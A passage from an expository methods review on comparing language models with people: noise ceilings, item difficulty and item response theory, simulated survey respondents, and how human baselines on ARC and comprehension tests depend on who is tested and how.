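A study that scores models by the variance they explain (R²) should compare those scores with the reliability of the human data, not with its square root, which is the ceiling for correlations. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) includes both rules in a checklist of common pitfalls. A reader has to check which kind of score a published ceiling of 0.75 applies to before working out how close a model came to it.

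### Predicting a group and predicting a person

The worked example concerns group averages. Researchers also ask how well a model predicts individuals, which requires a different ceiling. The table lists three ways to measure how predictable people are.

| Prediction | Human data needed | What limits the match |
|---|---|---|
| One group's average from another group's average | Two random halves of the participants | Sampling noise in both averages |
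| One person from the group's average | Each person's answers and the average of everyone else's | Lasting differences between people, and each person's own inconsistency |
| One person from the same person's earlier answers | The same questions, asked twice | Each person's own inconsistency |

A single study may need several of these methods. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, used split halves when their models predicted a person's own brain responses. To test predictions across people, they correlated each person with the average of all the others and with each other person individually.

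When people disagree, a model that receives only the question cannot predict every person's answer correctly. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A and 40 percent choose B. The model has no information about who will choose which, so its best strategy is to predict A for everyone. That makes 60 percent the highest accuracy it can expect, however accurately it represents how people reason.

If 60 percent of people answer A to a two-option question and 40 percent answer B, two people picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, the same calculation that gives expected agreement in kappa). A model that always answers A will agree with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time, which is more often than people agree with one another. The same is true of a model that always gives the majority answer on any two-option question, unless people are unanimous or split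 exactly in half. A model that picked A at random 60 percent of the time would behave much more like a member of the group, but it would agree with people only 52 percent of the time.

A model can also correlate more strongly with a person than two people correlate with each other. In the table for the ten-item test, the best possible model correlates 0.64 with a single person's pattern of right and wrong answers, while two people correlate only 0.41. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found the same effect in real survey data. It split respondents into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves across questions. On differences by ideology, the two halves correlated at 0.35, but a model trained on an earlier year's survey correlated at 0.47 with a half. The model's predictions contain no sampling noise of their own, so they can correlate better with a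 half than a second sample of people does. The model's correlation was below the ceiling for a half-sample, which is √0.35, or about 0.59.

Agreement between people is therefore a useful reference point, but a model can exceed it by tending to give the majority's answer. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded it on the silhouettes, but that does not make the model more humanlike than a person.

The ceiling for individuals rises if the model has information about each person and people differ in lasting ways. A 60/40 split could arise because 60 percent of people always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. A model with enough information about each person could then predict every answer. The split could also arise because each person picks A six times in ten. Information about the person would then be useless, and the ceiling would stay at 60 percent. The group's average is the same in both cases, so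 researchers have to ask people the same question again to tell them apart. In the first case everyone would repeat their answer, while in the second only 52 percent would.

Even the consistency of a person's own answers can understate how accurately a model could predict them. Someone who chooses A nine times in ten gives the same answer on two occasions 82 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts A for this person is right 90 percent of the time. If a study expresses a model's accuracy as a fraction of people's consistency, the model can therefore in principle score above 100 percent. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, for example, built simulated participants from interviews and survey answers, then compared their accuracy with how often the real participants gave the same answers two weeks later.

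Repeated answers are also harder to interpret for reasoning problems than for opinions, because the second answer may not be a fresh attempt. A participant may remember the solution from the first time, or may do better after thinking about the problem in between.

### How far to trust an estimated ceiling

A ceiling estimated from few items is imprecise. Suppose the half-to-half correlation of 0.60 came from a test of 40 items. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.77. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.93, and the model's 0.70 could be anywhere from 75 to 97 percent of it. With 400 items, the ceiling would lie between 0.83 and 0.89. Adding more random splits of the same data doesn't narrow the range, because every split uses the same items.

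With too few participants, the repeatable part of the data may be small compared with the noise, and the two halves may correlate near zero or even negatively. A negative number has no real square root, so researchers set negative correlations to zero. Maier and colleagues show that this raises the estimated ceiling on average, because it removes the most extreme underestimates and keeps the overestimates. The tutorial post also warns that the method works poorly when the halves barely agree. As a rough guide, it says that the writer's laboratory used the method on hundreds of images, with about 50 repetitions of each.

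Maier and colleagues tested the common estimators on simulated brain recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and compared the results with three real data sets. When every repetition came from the same person under the same conditions, the split-half method gave the right ceiling for averages, apart from the upward error with weak data. When the repetitions came from different people, it put the ceiling too low, though the error shrank as the number of people grew. This happens because the method counts all disagreement between the two halves as noise, including the part caused by lasting differences between people.

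Whether a reasoning study should count participants' individual habits as noise depends on what the model has to predict. If the model makes one prediction per item for people it has no data on, it cannot anticipate their individual habits, so those habits should count as noise. If researchers have fitted the model to the same participants, it may have picked up their habits and could exceed the estimated ceiling. Maier and colleagues think underestimated ceilings may explain why models of brain activity often appear to exceed them, though they mainly blame a different estimator, which extrapolates from small groups of people to an unlimited number.

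Researchers can report a ceiling in two ways without overstating its precision. The study of unconscious attitudes gave a range, from the correlation between two halves of the participants to the correlation between one half and the full sample. The upper figure is too high because the full sample includes that half and its noise. In the worked example, the range would be 0.60 to 0.89, with the estimated ceiling of 0.87 near the top. Maier and colleagues recommend giving a range for the model's score whenever the estimated ceiling may be too low, from the raw score to the score divided by the ceiling (0.70 to 0.81 in the example).

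The model's answers can be noisy too. If researchers ask a model each question only a few times, its success rates will vary between runs, which lowers the correlation further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares neural networks with human ratings of how authentic images look, accounts for this by multiplying the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If the model's success rates in the worked example had a reliability of 0.80, the highest correlation researchers could expect would be √(0.75 × 0.80), or 0.77. The model's correlation of 0.70 would then be 90 percent of that maximum. Researchers can usually avoid this correction by asking the model each question more times, which costs far less than recruiting more people.

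Low reliability weakens a correlation but doesn't usually erase it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) looks at how irrelevant text in a prompt changes models' answers, and whether it affects the same questions in different models. On one of its benchmarks, noise could have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.22 at worst. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise alone could not explain why they were so low, and the models were sensitive on different questions.

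The same reasoning applies to the ARC puzzles, where human and model success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34. Noise in the human data could hide a perfect match only if the reliability of those data were about 0.1, in which case success rates from two halves of the participants would correlate at only about 0.05. A split-half check would show whether the human data are anywhere near that unreliable. If they are not, people and models really find different puzzles hard.

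### Matching the average without varying like people

A model can reach the ceiling for agreement with human averages and still behave unlike any group of people. For example, a model that predicts exactly what share of the population will miss each item reaches the ceiling without making any of those mistakes itself. Researchers who want a model to stand in for participants also need its answers to vary as people's do, both between simulated people and when the same simulated person answers again.

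*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemma 4 31B. One test used a personality questionnaire with three pairs of identically worded items. The 194 people gave the same answer to both items in a pair about 73 percent of the time. The models answered on behalf of these people from short demographic profiles, and their rate of matching answers ranged from 54 percent for Qwen3.8-27B to 99 percent for Gemma. Seven of the nine models gave matching answers more often than the people did.

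The difference between people and models was even clearer in another test, which asked yes-or-no questions about values and then asked them again in different words. The 64 people gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight models never changed an answer. Someone who wanted a dependable adviser might welcome that consistency, but it does not closely resemble how people answer surveys.

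A model can repeat its answers reliably and still contradict itself. Scout gave the same answer to identical personality items about 93 percent of the time, well above the human figure. But it agreed with both of two opposite statements, or disagreed with both, about 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people. A test that used only repeated items would have made Scout look unusually consistent.

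In the one of these tests closest to a reasoning problem, people and models rated how likely a claim was if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of scientists agreed with it. About 48 percent of people at least once rated the claim less likely when more scientists agreed, but none of the models did. A researcher who used the models to study how people weigh expert opinion would miss this pattern.

These results come from surveys, not reasoning tests. Eight of the nine models answered without reasoning first, and the ninth used a low reasoning setting. Reasoning might make a model more or less consistent. The human figure for repeated items also rests on only three pairs. The company Artificial Societies funded the work, and most of the team work there. But the models erred in both directions on repeated items, so adding randomness to their answers would not make them all more humanlike. Qwen already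 changed its answers more than people did, and added randomness would widen that gap.

A simulated group's answers also have to vary together in the way people's do. Chidichimo and colleagues included a control that used no language model and drew each answer at random, in proportion to how often people gave it. On a personality questionnaire, only about 5 percent of the control's answers would have had to change to match the human shares, compared with at least 38 percent for the language models. But because it drew each answer separately, it lost the links between answers. Its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.04 for a second control that kept those links. A simulated group could lose such links on a reasoning test too, if people who fall for one trick question tend to fall for others.

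Models also have trouble predicting where people will disagree. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.92 on how much the answers to each question varied, so nearly all of that pattern was repeatable. The model correlated with the full sample at only 0.31 before training on earlier surveys, and at most 0.44 afterwards. Noise in the human data would limit a perfect model to about 0.98, so it explains almost none of the shortfall.

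## Do models find hard what people find hard?

The ARC puzzles that were hard for people only loosely matched those that were hard for models, but people and models tended to fail the same abductive reasoning items. Researchers mainly use four measures of item difficulty to test how closely the two match.

### Four measures of difficulty

The most direct measure of how hard people find an item is the failure rate, as in the ten-item test, but it requires many test-takers. Without that data, researchers often use expert ratings, such as a label of easy, medium or hard, or the school grade an item was written for. These ratings are predictions of what people will find hard, and they can be wrong. Researchers also use response time, assuming that people spend longer on harder items, but a long item also takes longer to read.

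The fourth measure comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models place solvers and items on one scale, so that each solver has an ability and each item a difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, which needs only one number per item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Researchers use software to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which solvers got which items right.

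The next table applies the formula to two solvers. The last column supposes a test with 50 items of each difficulty.

| Solver | Chance on an item of difficulty 0 | Chance on an item of difficulty 2 | Expected errors on 50 items of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 73% | 27% | 13 and 37 |
| Ability 5 | 99% | 95% | 0.3 and 2.4 |

The weaker solver's errors clearly separate the harder items from the easier ones. The stronger solver misses about three items in all, so its results on most of the harder items look the same as on the easier ones. A very able model's few errors are therefore weak evidence about difficulty unless there are many items or the model attempts each one many times. Even with 20 attempts at each item, the stronger solver has a 38 percent chance of never missing a given harder item. With 100 attempts, it would miss a harder item about five times on average and an easier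 one less than once.

If every solver answers every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates, because an item's fitted difficulty depends only on how many solvers got it right. The model is more useful when different people have answered different items, because it can account for differences in their ability. For example, a 60 percent failure rate among strong students indicates a harder item than the same rate among weak students.

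Extended versions of the item response model add a number for how sharply an item separates strong solvers from weak ones, and another for lucky guesses. On a four-option item of difficulty 2, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, a solver of ability 1 would have a 45 percent chance of answering correctly, compared with 27 percent if the model ignored guessing.

### Models' difficulty and human ratings

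Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison by number of models in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected published results for six sets of questions, each answered by more than 4,000 language models, and fitted a Rasch model to each set to estimate how hard each question was. These estimates also held for newer models outside the sample, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

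They then compared these difficulties with measures meant to reflect difficulty for people, including school grade, expert ratings, answer length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, items with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on MATH.

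Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things hard. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of the measures of human difficulty, such as answer length, is based on whether people got the items right. The measures also don't consistently agree with one another, so some of them must be poor guides to human difficulty. A low correlation between answer length and how hard models find an item could mean that models differ from people, or that answer length is a bad stand-in for human failure.

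In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 harder maths questions to 35 models, whose accuracy ranged from 13 to 95 percent. The questions came with difficulty levels on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an organisation that prepares students for maths competitions. These levels had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the difficulties fitted to the models' answers. Here too, a question can have a "human" rating even if no person has tried it, because language models can apply the scale automatically, although it is meant to describe difficulty for people.

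Li, Xu and colleagues prefer fitted difficulty to the plain error rate because it accounts for which models got a question right. In their example, 37 percent of the models solved each of two questions, but the fitted difficulties were 0.60 and 0.78. They attribute the gap to some strong models that solved only the first question. The Rasch model can't produce that gap from a complete table of answers, since it uses only the number of correct answers per question. The gap more likely comes from the 400 simulated solvers they added to the data, or from error in the fitting. Without the simulated solvers, fitted difficulty and the plain error rate had the same correlation with the human ratings, to three decimal places.

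### Models' difficulty and people's results

School tests allow a better comparison because large numbers of students have taken them. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters on 549 items in reading, US history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren. They also tested the models on 504 Cambridge reading items for learners of English.

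The measure was the probability a model gave to the right option, averaged over four orderings of the options. It makes capable models easier to study, because a model can answer two items correctly and still be less sure of one. If models and students find the same items hard, this probability should be lower on items that more students miss.

The relationship was strongest on the Cambridge items for intermediate learners, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 across models. It was weaker on the NAEP items and varied by grade. On some fourth-grade history items it was negative, with models more confident on the items that students found harder. The models received written descriptions in place of the pictures in some history and economics items, which may have lowered the agreement. The models resembled one another far more than they resembled the students.

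Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model to their answers to estimate how hard each question was for them. The rank correlation between question difficulty for the models and for real students was 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam, about 0.3 on two reading tests and 0.39 on the maths part of the SAT, an American college admission test. Noise in the human data can't explain the low correlation on the medical exam, since more than 300 students had answered each question.

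The medical items reveal little about what models find hard, because most were too easy for them. On 76 percent of the items, at most two of the 21 models answered incorrectly. This was still true of 70 percent of the items in the hardest third for students. Of the items in the easiest third for students, no more than 1.3 percent on any of the four tests were answered incorrectly by over half of the models. The results of models and people on these exams therefore differ mainly because models pass items that people fail.

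Agreement seems to be lowest on tests of knowledge. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may be more like people in understanding a text than in recalling facts. Students can fail a medical question because they never learned the fact it depends on, but a model trained on a lot of medical text has probably learned it.

Abductive reasoning items depend less on stored facts, and people and models agreed much more on which of these items were hard. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the share of models that solved an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after controlling for item length.

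People and models can find the same item hard without reasoning about it in the same way. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that puzzles with familiar answers were easier for both, while most other features of the puzzles made little difference to either. People and models both meet common words more often than rare ones, which alone could make the same puzzles easy for both.

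### Types of item and single items

The types of problem that are hard for people can also be hard for models, even when the hardest examples of each type differ. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, studied this with garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation before the end corrects it, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers tend to think the man hunted the deer, though the sentence doesn't state what he hunted. When asked whether he did, most people answer yes, which the study counts as wrong.

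The study used six types of sentence, three with the misleading word order and three with the clauses reversed ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"). Some sentences replaced the deer with a child to make the wrong reading implausible. Others used a verb such as "washed", which needs no object because people can wash themselves. Each participant saw one sentence, a word at a time, and had five seconds to answer one question. Ten people answered each question. Participants correctly answered 95 percent of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37 percent of the critical ones.

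Models made the same kind of mistake, though less often. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 percent. The order of difficulty across the six types was much the same for all the models as for people, and model size made little difference. Agreement with people on single items was lower, but it increased with model size in every model family.

Part of the gap between the two levels comes from how the study measured them. The average for a sentence type draws on hundreds of human answers, but the figure for a single item draws on ten, so it is noisier, which lowers the correlation. Amouyal and colleagues also used Spearman's correlation for the six types and Kendall's tau for single items, and tau usually gives lower values. For example, if a model ranks the six types as people do except for swapping two neighbours, Spearman's correlation is 0.94 and tau is 0.87.

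The size effect is harder to dismiss, because the human data and the measure were the same for every model. It suggests that larger models capture some of the differences between sentences of the same type. A researcher who compared only the averages for the six types would have missed this effect.

### Questions that a model had already failed

School exams contain few items that are easy for people and hard for models. Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for such items when they built *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, drawn from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested still answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, those five averaged 86 percent. Errors in visual perception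 accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers.

The exam shows that some questions are easy for people but hard for models. It can't show how common these questions are, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose them. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of 10,000 easy questions. A test built from those failures would have 100 questions, and the model would score zero on it despite having passed the other 9,900. The exam also can't show whether people and models rank questions alike by difficulty, because people find all of its questions easy, so the questions differ little in how hard they are for people.

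Choosing questions that models failed in the past also selects some that they missed by chance. A model with a 95 percent chance of answering each of 10,000 questions correctly would miss about 500. If it tried those 500 again, it would get about 475 right without having improved. A high score on questions that earlier models failed may therefore reflect real progress, or it may partly reflect chance in the original failures.

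Repeated tries help to separate slips from lasting weaknesses, but the consistency score depends on the number of tries. A solver with a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get all five independent tries at a question right only 86 percent of the time. Knowing which questions a model repeatedly fails would be more informative.

### Estimating what people will find hard

Like a good teacher, a model might be able to predict that people will find an item hard even if it can easily answer the item itself. Test publishers would like to use models this way because trying out new items on real students is slow and expensive. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore also showed each model the items with their correct answers and asked how difficult the items were.

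The models' estimates of question difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with how hard students found the questions. GPT-4.1's estimates did best at 0.44, ahead of the more capable GPT-5's at 0.34. How hard the models themselves found the questions also correlated at 0.28 with student difficulty, averaged over the four tests. The paper reports that this match was weaker than that of the estimates, which is true compared with the best estimators but not with the typical model.

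Asking models to play a weak, average or strong student had mixed effects. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over these roles raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. But when models answered the questions as a weak student, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and they did not make the mistakes such a student would.

Li, Chen and colleagues also conclude that models lack insight into their own limits, because a model's difficulty estimates hardly predict which items it gets wrong. Items a model missed had higher estimates than items it got right in only 56 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent by chance. But the models were estimating difficulty in general, with the answer in front of them, rather than their own chance of failing. On the medical exam, how difficult an item is for models is almost unrelated to how difficult it is for students, so even a perfect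 judge of difficulty for students would predict the models' errors poorly.

In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (July 2026), Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked models, including newer ones, to label reading and writing items from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. The final comparison used 217 items, 65 of which were hard according to student data. GPT-4.1 labelled 28 of the 65 as hard, GPT-5.4 labelled three and GPT-5 none. GPT-5.4 labelled 92 percent of the medium items and more than half of the hard ones as easy.

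The newer models' labels still partly tracked true difficulty. With default settings, the rank correlation between labels and true levels was 0.50 for GPT-4.1, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. The gap was much wider on a version of kappa that penalises labels more the further they are from the true level. GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 on this measure, and the other two scored 0.20. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 put the items in roughly the right order but rated nearly all of the medium and hard ones too easy. Telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.14 to 0.43 on a larger set of items, which fits this explanation.

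ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, did best after Wang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 items labelled with their true difficulty levels. It reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1 at its best setting. Real student data evidently contain information about difficulty that the large models don't use unprompted. The two studies share several authors and both use a set of 1,338 reading and writing items, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

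Models do not always estimate difficulty so poorly. Acquaye and colleagues' simulated classrooms closely tracked real maths results for the oldest group, but they estimated an item's difficulty from how many simulated students failed it, not by asking a model directly how hard it was.

### When an item favours one group

If people and models find different items hard, the same total score may not mean the same thing for both. Psychologists face this problem when they compare people across languages or cultures, and they check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same ability have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to:

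P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

An item can break this rule even when the groups are equally able. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models. At an ability of 1, a person has a 73 percent chance of getting it right and a model has a 27 percent chance. An item that requires careful inspection of a picture might be harder for models in this way, while one about a rare disease might be easier for them. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of item could give people and models the same average score, which would hide both differences.

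One group can score higher than the other even if a test measures the same thing in both, because that group may be more able. In the Rasch model, greater ability raises a solver's chances on every item but leaves the order of difficulty unchanged. If a test measured the same thing in people and models, the item difficulties estimated for each would therefore match closely, apart from noise. Li, Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.13 to 0.39, far too low for a close match. These correlations are not a clean test, though, because nearly every model passed many of the items and the SAT data sorted items into only three difficulty levels.

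A better check would match people and models by their scores on the rest of the test, then compare how often each group answers the item in question correctly. Matching is difficult when the models score higher than almost everyone, because few people have similar scores. The check also assumes that most of the other items are fair to both groups.

The condition can fail between models too. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average score, but it would be odd to say the model had become more intelligent in general.

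### Tests made for AI and ratings of demands

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits in AI systems and build new tests for them. The makers of a human test define a trait, write items that should reflect it, try them on a sample of the intended population and keep the items that work. A score has its usual meaning only because of that work, and nobody has repeated it for models. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may also mean nothing for a model, and models may differ in ways that have no human counterpart.

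The paper describes several difficulties with the proposal. It is unclear whether one model corresponds to a person or to a whole population, and what a representative sample of models would be. A public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few originals, and new models could soon make any sample out of date. The choice of models also affects existing work. When Li, Xu and colleagues fitted difficulties using only the 11 Qwen models in their sample, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28.

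Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test can be useful without measuring a trait. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this argument for models trained on the same data, but not for comparisons between models and people. The tests they propose, designed only for AI, don't provide such comparisons either. To find out whether a model reasons like a person, researchers need items that both can attempt, and these tests may not have any.

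Researchers can instead describe each item by what it demands of a solver, rather than by who fails it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, the language model GPT-4o uses 18 scoring guides to rate each item from 0 to 5 on demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science.

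Researchers can then see how a model's success changes as each demand rises and profile its abilities. Unlike difficulty estimates based on many solvers' results, the ratings don't depend on which other models took the test. They can also help predict a model's success on a new item. Zhou and colleagues contrast this approach with statistical studies of groups of models, one of which found three underlying abilities and another only one.

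Such ratings could help explain why difficulty differs between people and models. People might fail two items equally often, one because it requires rare knowledge and the other because it requires a long chain of logic. A model might find the first easy and the second hard. To test this explanation, researchers would need human results on the same rated items and ratings they could trust. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that any list of abilities reflects the culture that produced it. GPT-4o's ratings are also judgments, and an item may be hard for people or models for a reason that none of the scales covers.

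## Which people, tested how, set the human standard?

A human baseline consists of the human results that researchers compare a model against, together with the people and conditions that produced them. For example, the 60 percent figure for people on ARC puzzles comes from one group of online workers on their first attempts. A different group or different rules would give a different figure.

### One test, several human scores

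*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected human answers to all 800 public puzzles in the original ARC, half from a training set and half from a harder evaluation set. The study paid 1,729 online workers, most of whom received five puzzles each, so an average of ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. Participants had three attempts at a puzzle and learned after each attempt whether their answer was right.

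| Attempts allowed | Training set: average success rate | Training set: solved by at least one person | Evaluation set: average success rate | Evaluation set: solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

After three attempts, at least one person had solved 790 of the 800 puzzles. No individual solved nearly that many, since nobody saw more than a few puzzles. If each person has only a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. The pooled figure shows that nearly every puzzle can be solved by someone, but the matching figure for models would be the share of puzzles solved by at least one of ten models.

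Participants' scores varied widely around the average. On the training set, 40 percent of participants solved every puzzle they received and 9 percent solved none. If every participant had a 76 percent chance of solving each of five puzzles, about 26 percent would solve all five and almost nobody would fail all five. Some of those who solved none may have dropped out early.

Allowing extra attempts can change the gap between people and models. One of the best systems of 2024, built on GPT-4o, solved 38.5 percent of the evaluation puzzles with one attempt and 42 percent with two. People gained far more from their second attempt, so their lead grew from 9 percentage points to 18. An attempt also meant something different for the GPT-4o system, which wrote about 8,000 programs and used a vote among them to choose which answers to submit.

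The number of attempts people are allowed also affects how they compare with newer models. In the 2026 study of ARC errors, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 81 percent, which is 21 points above people's first-attempt score on the training set but only 5 points above their score after three attempts.

### Who takes the test

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave the same 75 ARC puzzles to two groups. The first group, 40 people from a university job board, earned $30 each, worked under supervision on a video call, and solved about 90 percent. The second group, 220 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned $5 each plus 10 to 20 cents per puzzle solved, and solved about 80 percent. A model that scored 85 percent would be below the first standard and above the second. Recruitment and pay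 may not explain the whole difference, because the second group also had to switch between screens to see the examples and the grid they were drawing.

Some baselines rest on very few people. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can sort and compare them. Two people did each English task and one person did each task in another language. All were men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. The human score of 95 percent for judging sentiment in Arabic, compared with 77.5 percent for the best model, comes from one person judging fewer than 50 texts.

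Expert participants usually raise the human standard, but only if the task has clear answers. When the English annotators in *HUME* sorted texts by emotion, they matched the official labels only 46 percent of the time and often disagreed with each other. A model that beats them on such a task may have learned the habits of whoever wrote the labels.

Low pay can reduce effort and make a model look better by comparison. LeGris and colleagues paid $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and note that paying only for correct answers might have changed the results. The human average is also uncertain when participants leave early. In the evaluation group, 242 of 946 participants did not finish. The average after three attempts would be 55.9 percent if those participants had failed every remaining puzzle and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all, so a model that scored 60 percent could be above or below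 the average person.

Researchers use attention checks, questions with obvious answers, to find participants who aren't reading. Removing these people brings the baseline closer to what people can do when they try. Removing people for low scores on the test itself is more questionable, because it automatically raises the average. Ahn and colleagues left out 13 online workers who solved ten or fewer puzzles. If those 13 had averaged 10 percent, including them would have lowered the group's score from 80 to about 76 percent. A similar bias arises if researchers drop careless people but count a model's badly formatted answers as wrong.

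### What the participants have to do

Participants in the H-ARC study worked through a practice puzzle and had to pass a quiz on the instructions before they began. If a model gets only a short prompt, part of any human advantage may come from this preparation. A model may also gain an advantage if its prompt contains worked examples that people never saw.

A time limit can add errors that people would correct if they had longer. These errors can make the model score higher than people, or hide people's advantage if the model does as badly as people in a hurry. Participants in the H-ARC study had no time limit for each puzzle, while readers of the garden-path sentences had five seconds to answer. A cap on the length of a model's reasoning trace has a similar effect on the model.

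People also get tired. Cowley and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, note that researchers can run an algorithm on many trials without worrying about fatigue. People's accuracy fell slightly over Ahn and colleagues' 75 puzzles, so a long test may understate what people can do on each item.

People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, while models often receive them as numbers. Beger and colleagues found that a model can succeed or fail depending on whether it receives the puzzles as text or pictures.

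### A dispute over simple statements

A dispute over how well language models understand simple statements involved several of these choices. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) tested 400 people and seven models on 40 questions about who did what to whom. One item states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy, to which the right answer is yes.

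Dentella and colleagues had each person answer 20 of 40 questions, three times each. The models answered all 40 three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best at 83 percent, followed by Falcon and Llama 2 at 66 percent. People averaged about 90 percent and changed their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language. They added that 51 people had perfect scores, so even the best model did worse than the best people. But that compares the top eighth of a large group of people with a single model.

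Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* that the study overestimated people and underestimated models. They gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, as in the original study, while the rest saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. The table adds the one-word scores of two original models from a preprint of the same work, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

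| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90% |
| New participants who could reread the statement | 85.2% |
| New participants who could not reread it | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

Whether people beat GPT-4 thus depends on whether they could reread the text. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading because listeners usually hear a sentence once, and they regard searching a text for the answer as problem-solving. But they acknowledge that a model has access to the whole text while it answers. If both sides should have the same access, the version with rereading is the better match, and in that version people still beat all seven original models. Falcon's lead over people who could not reread also means little, because it is small and comes from only 40 questions.

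The newer models' results are stronger evidence, because these models beat people in both versions. Their perfect scores show that the original result does not apply to language models in general, but not that the 2023 models were better than reported.

Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge the models' 840 open-length answers, and overruled the original marking only when at least 80 percent of the judges agreed. The judges accepted 191 answers that the original study had marked wrong and rejected 54 that it had marked right. They did not reach 80 percent agreement either way on about 38 percent of the answers, so many of these answers were hard to mark.

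Some questions also have debatable answers. In one item, Steve hugs Molly, who then kisses Donna, and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is no, but a reader may assume that Donna returned the kiss. Two-fifths of the questions concerned actions that people often return, such as hugging and greeting. People made more errors on these, as did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Marking this inference as a failure of understanding penalises people and models for making the same assumption.

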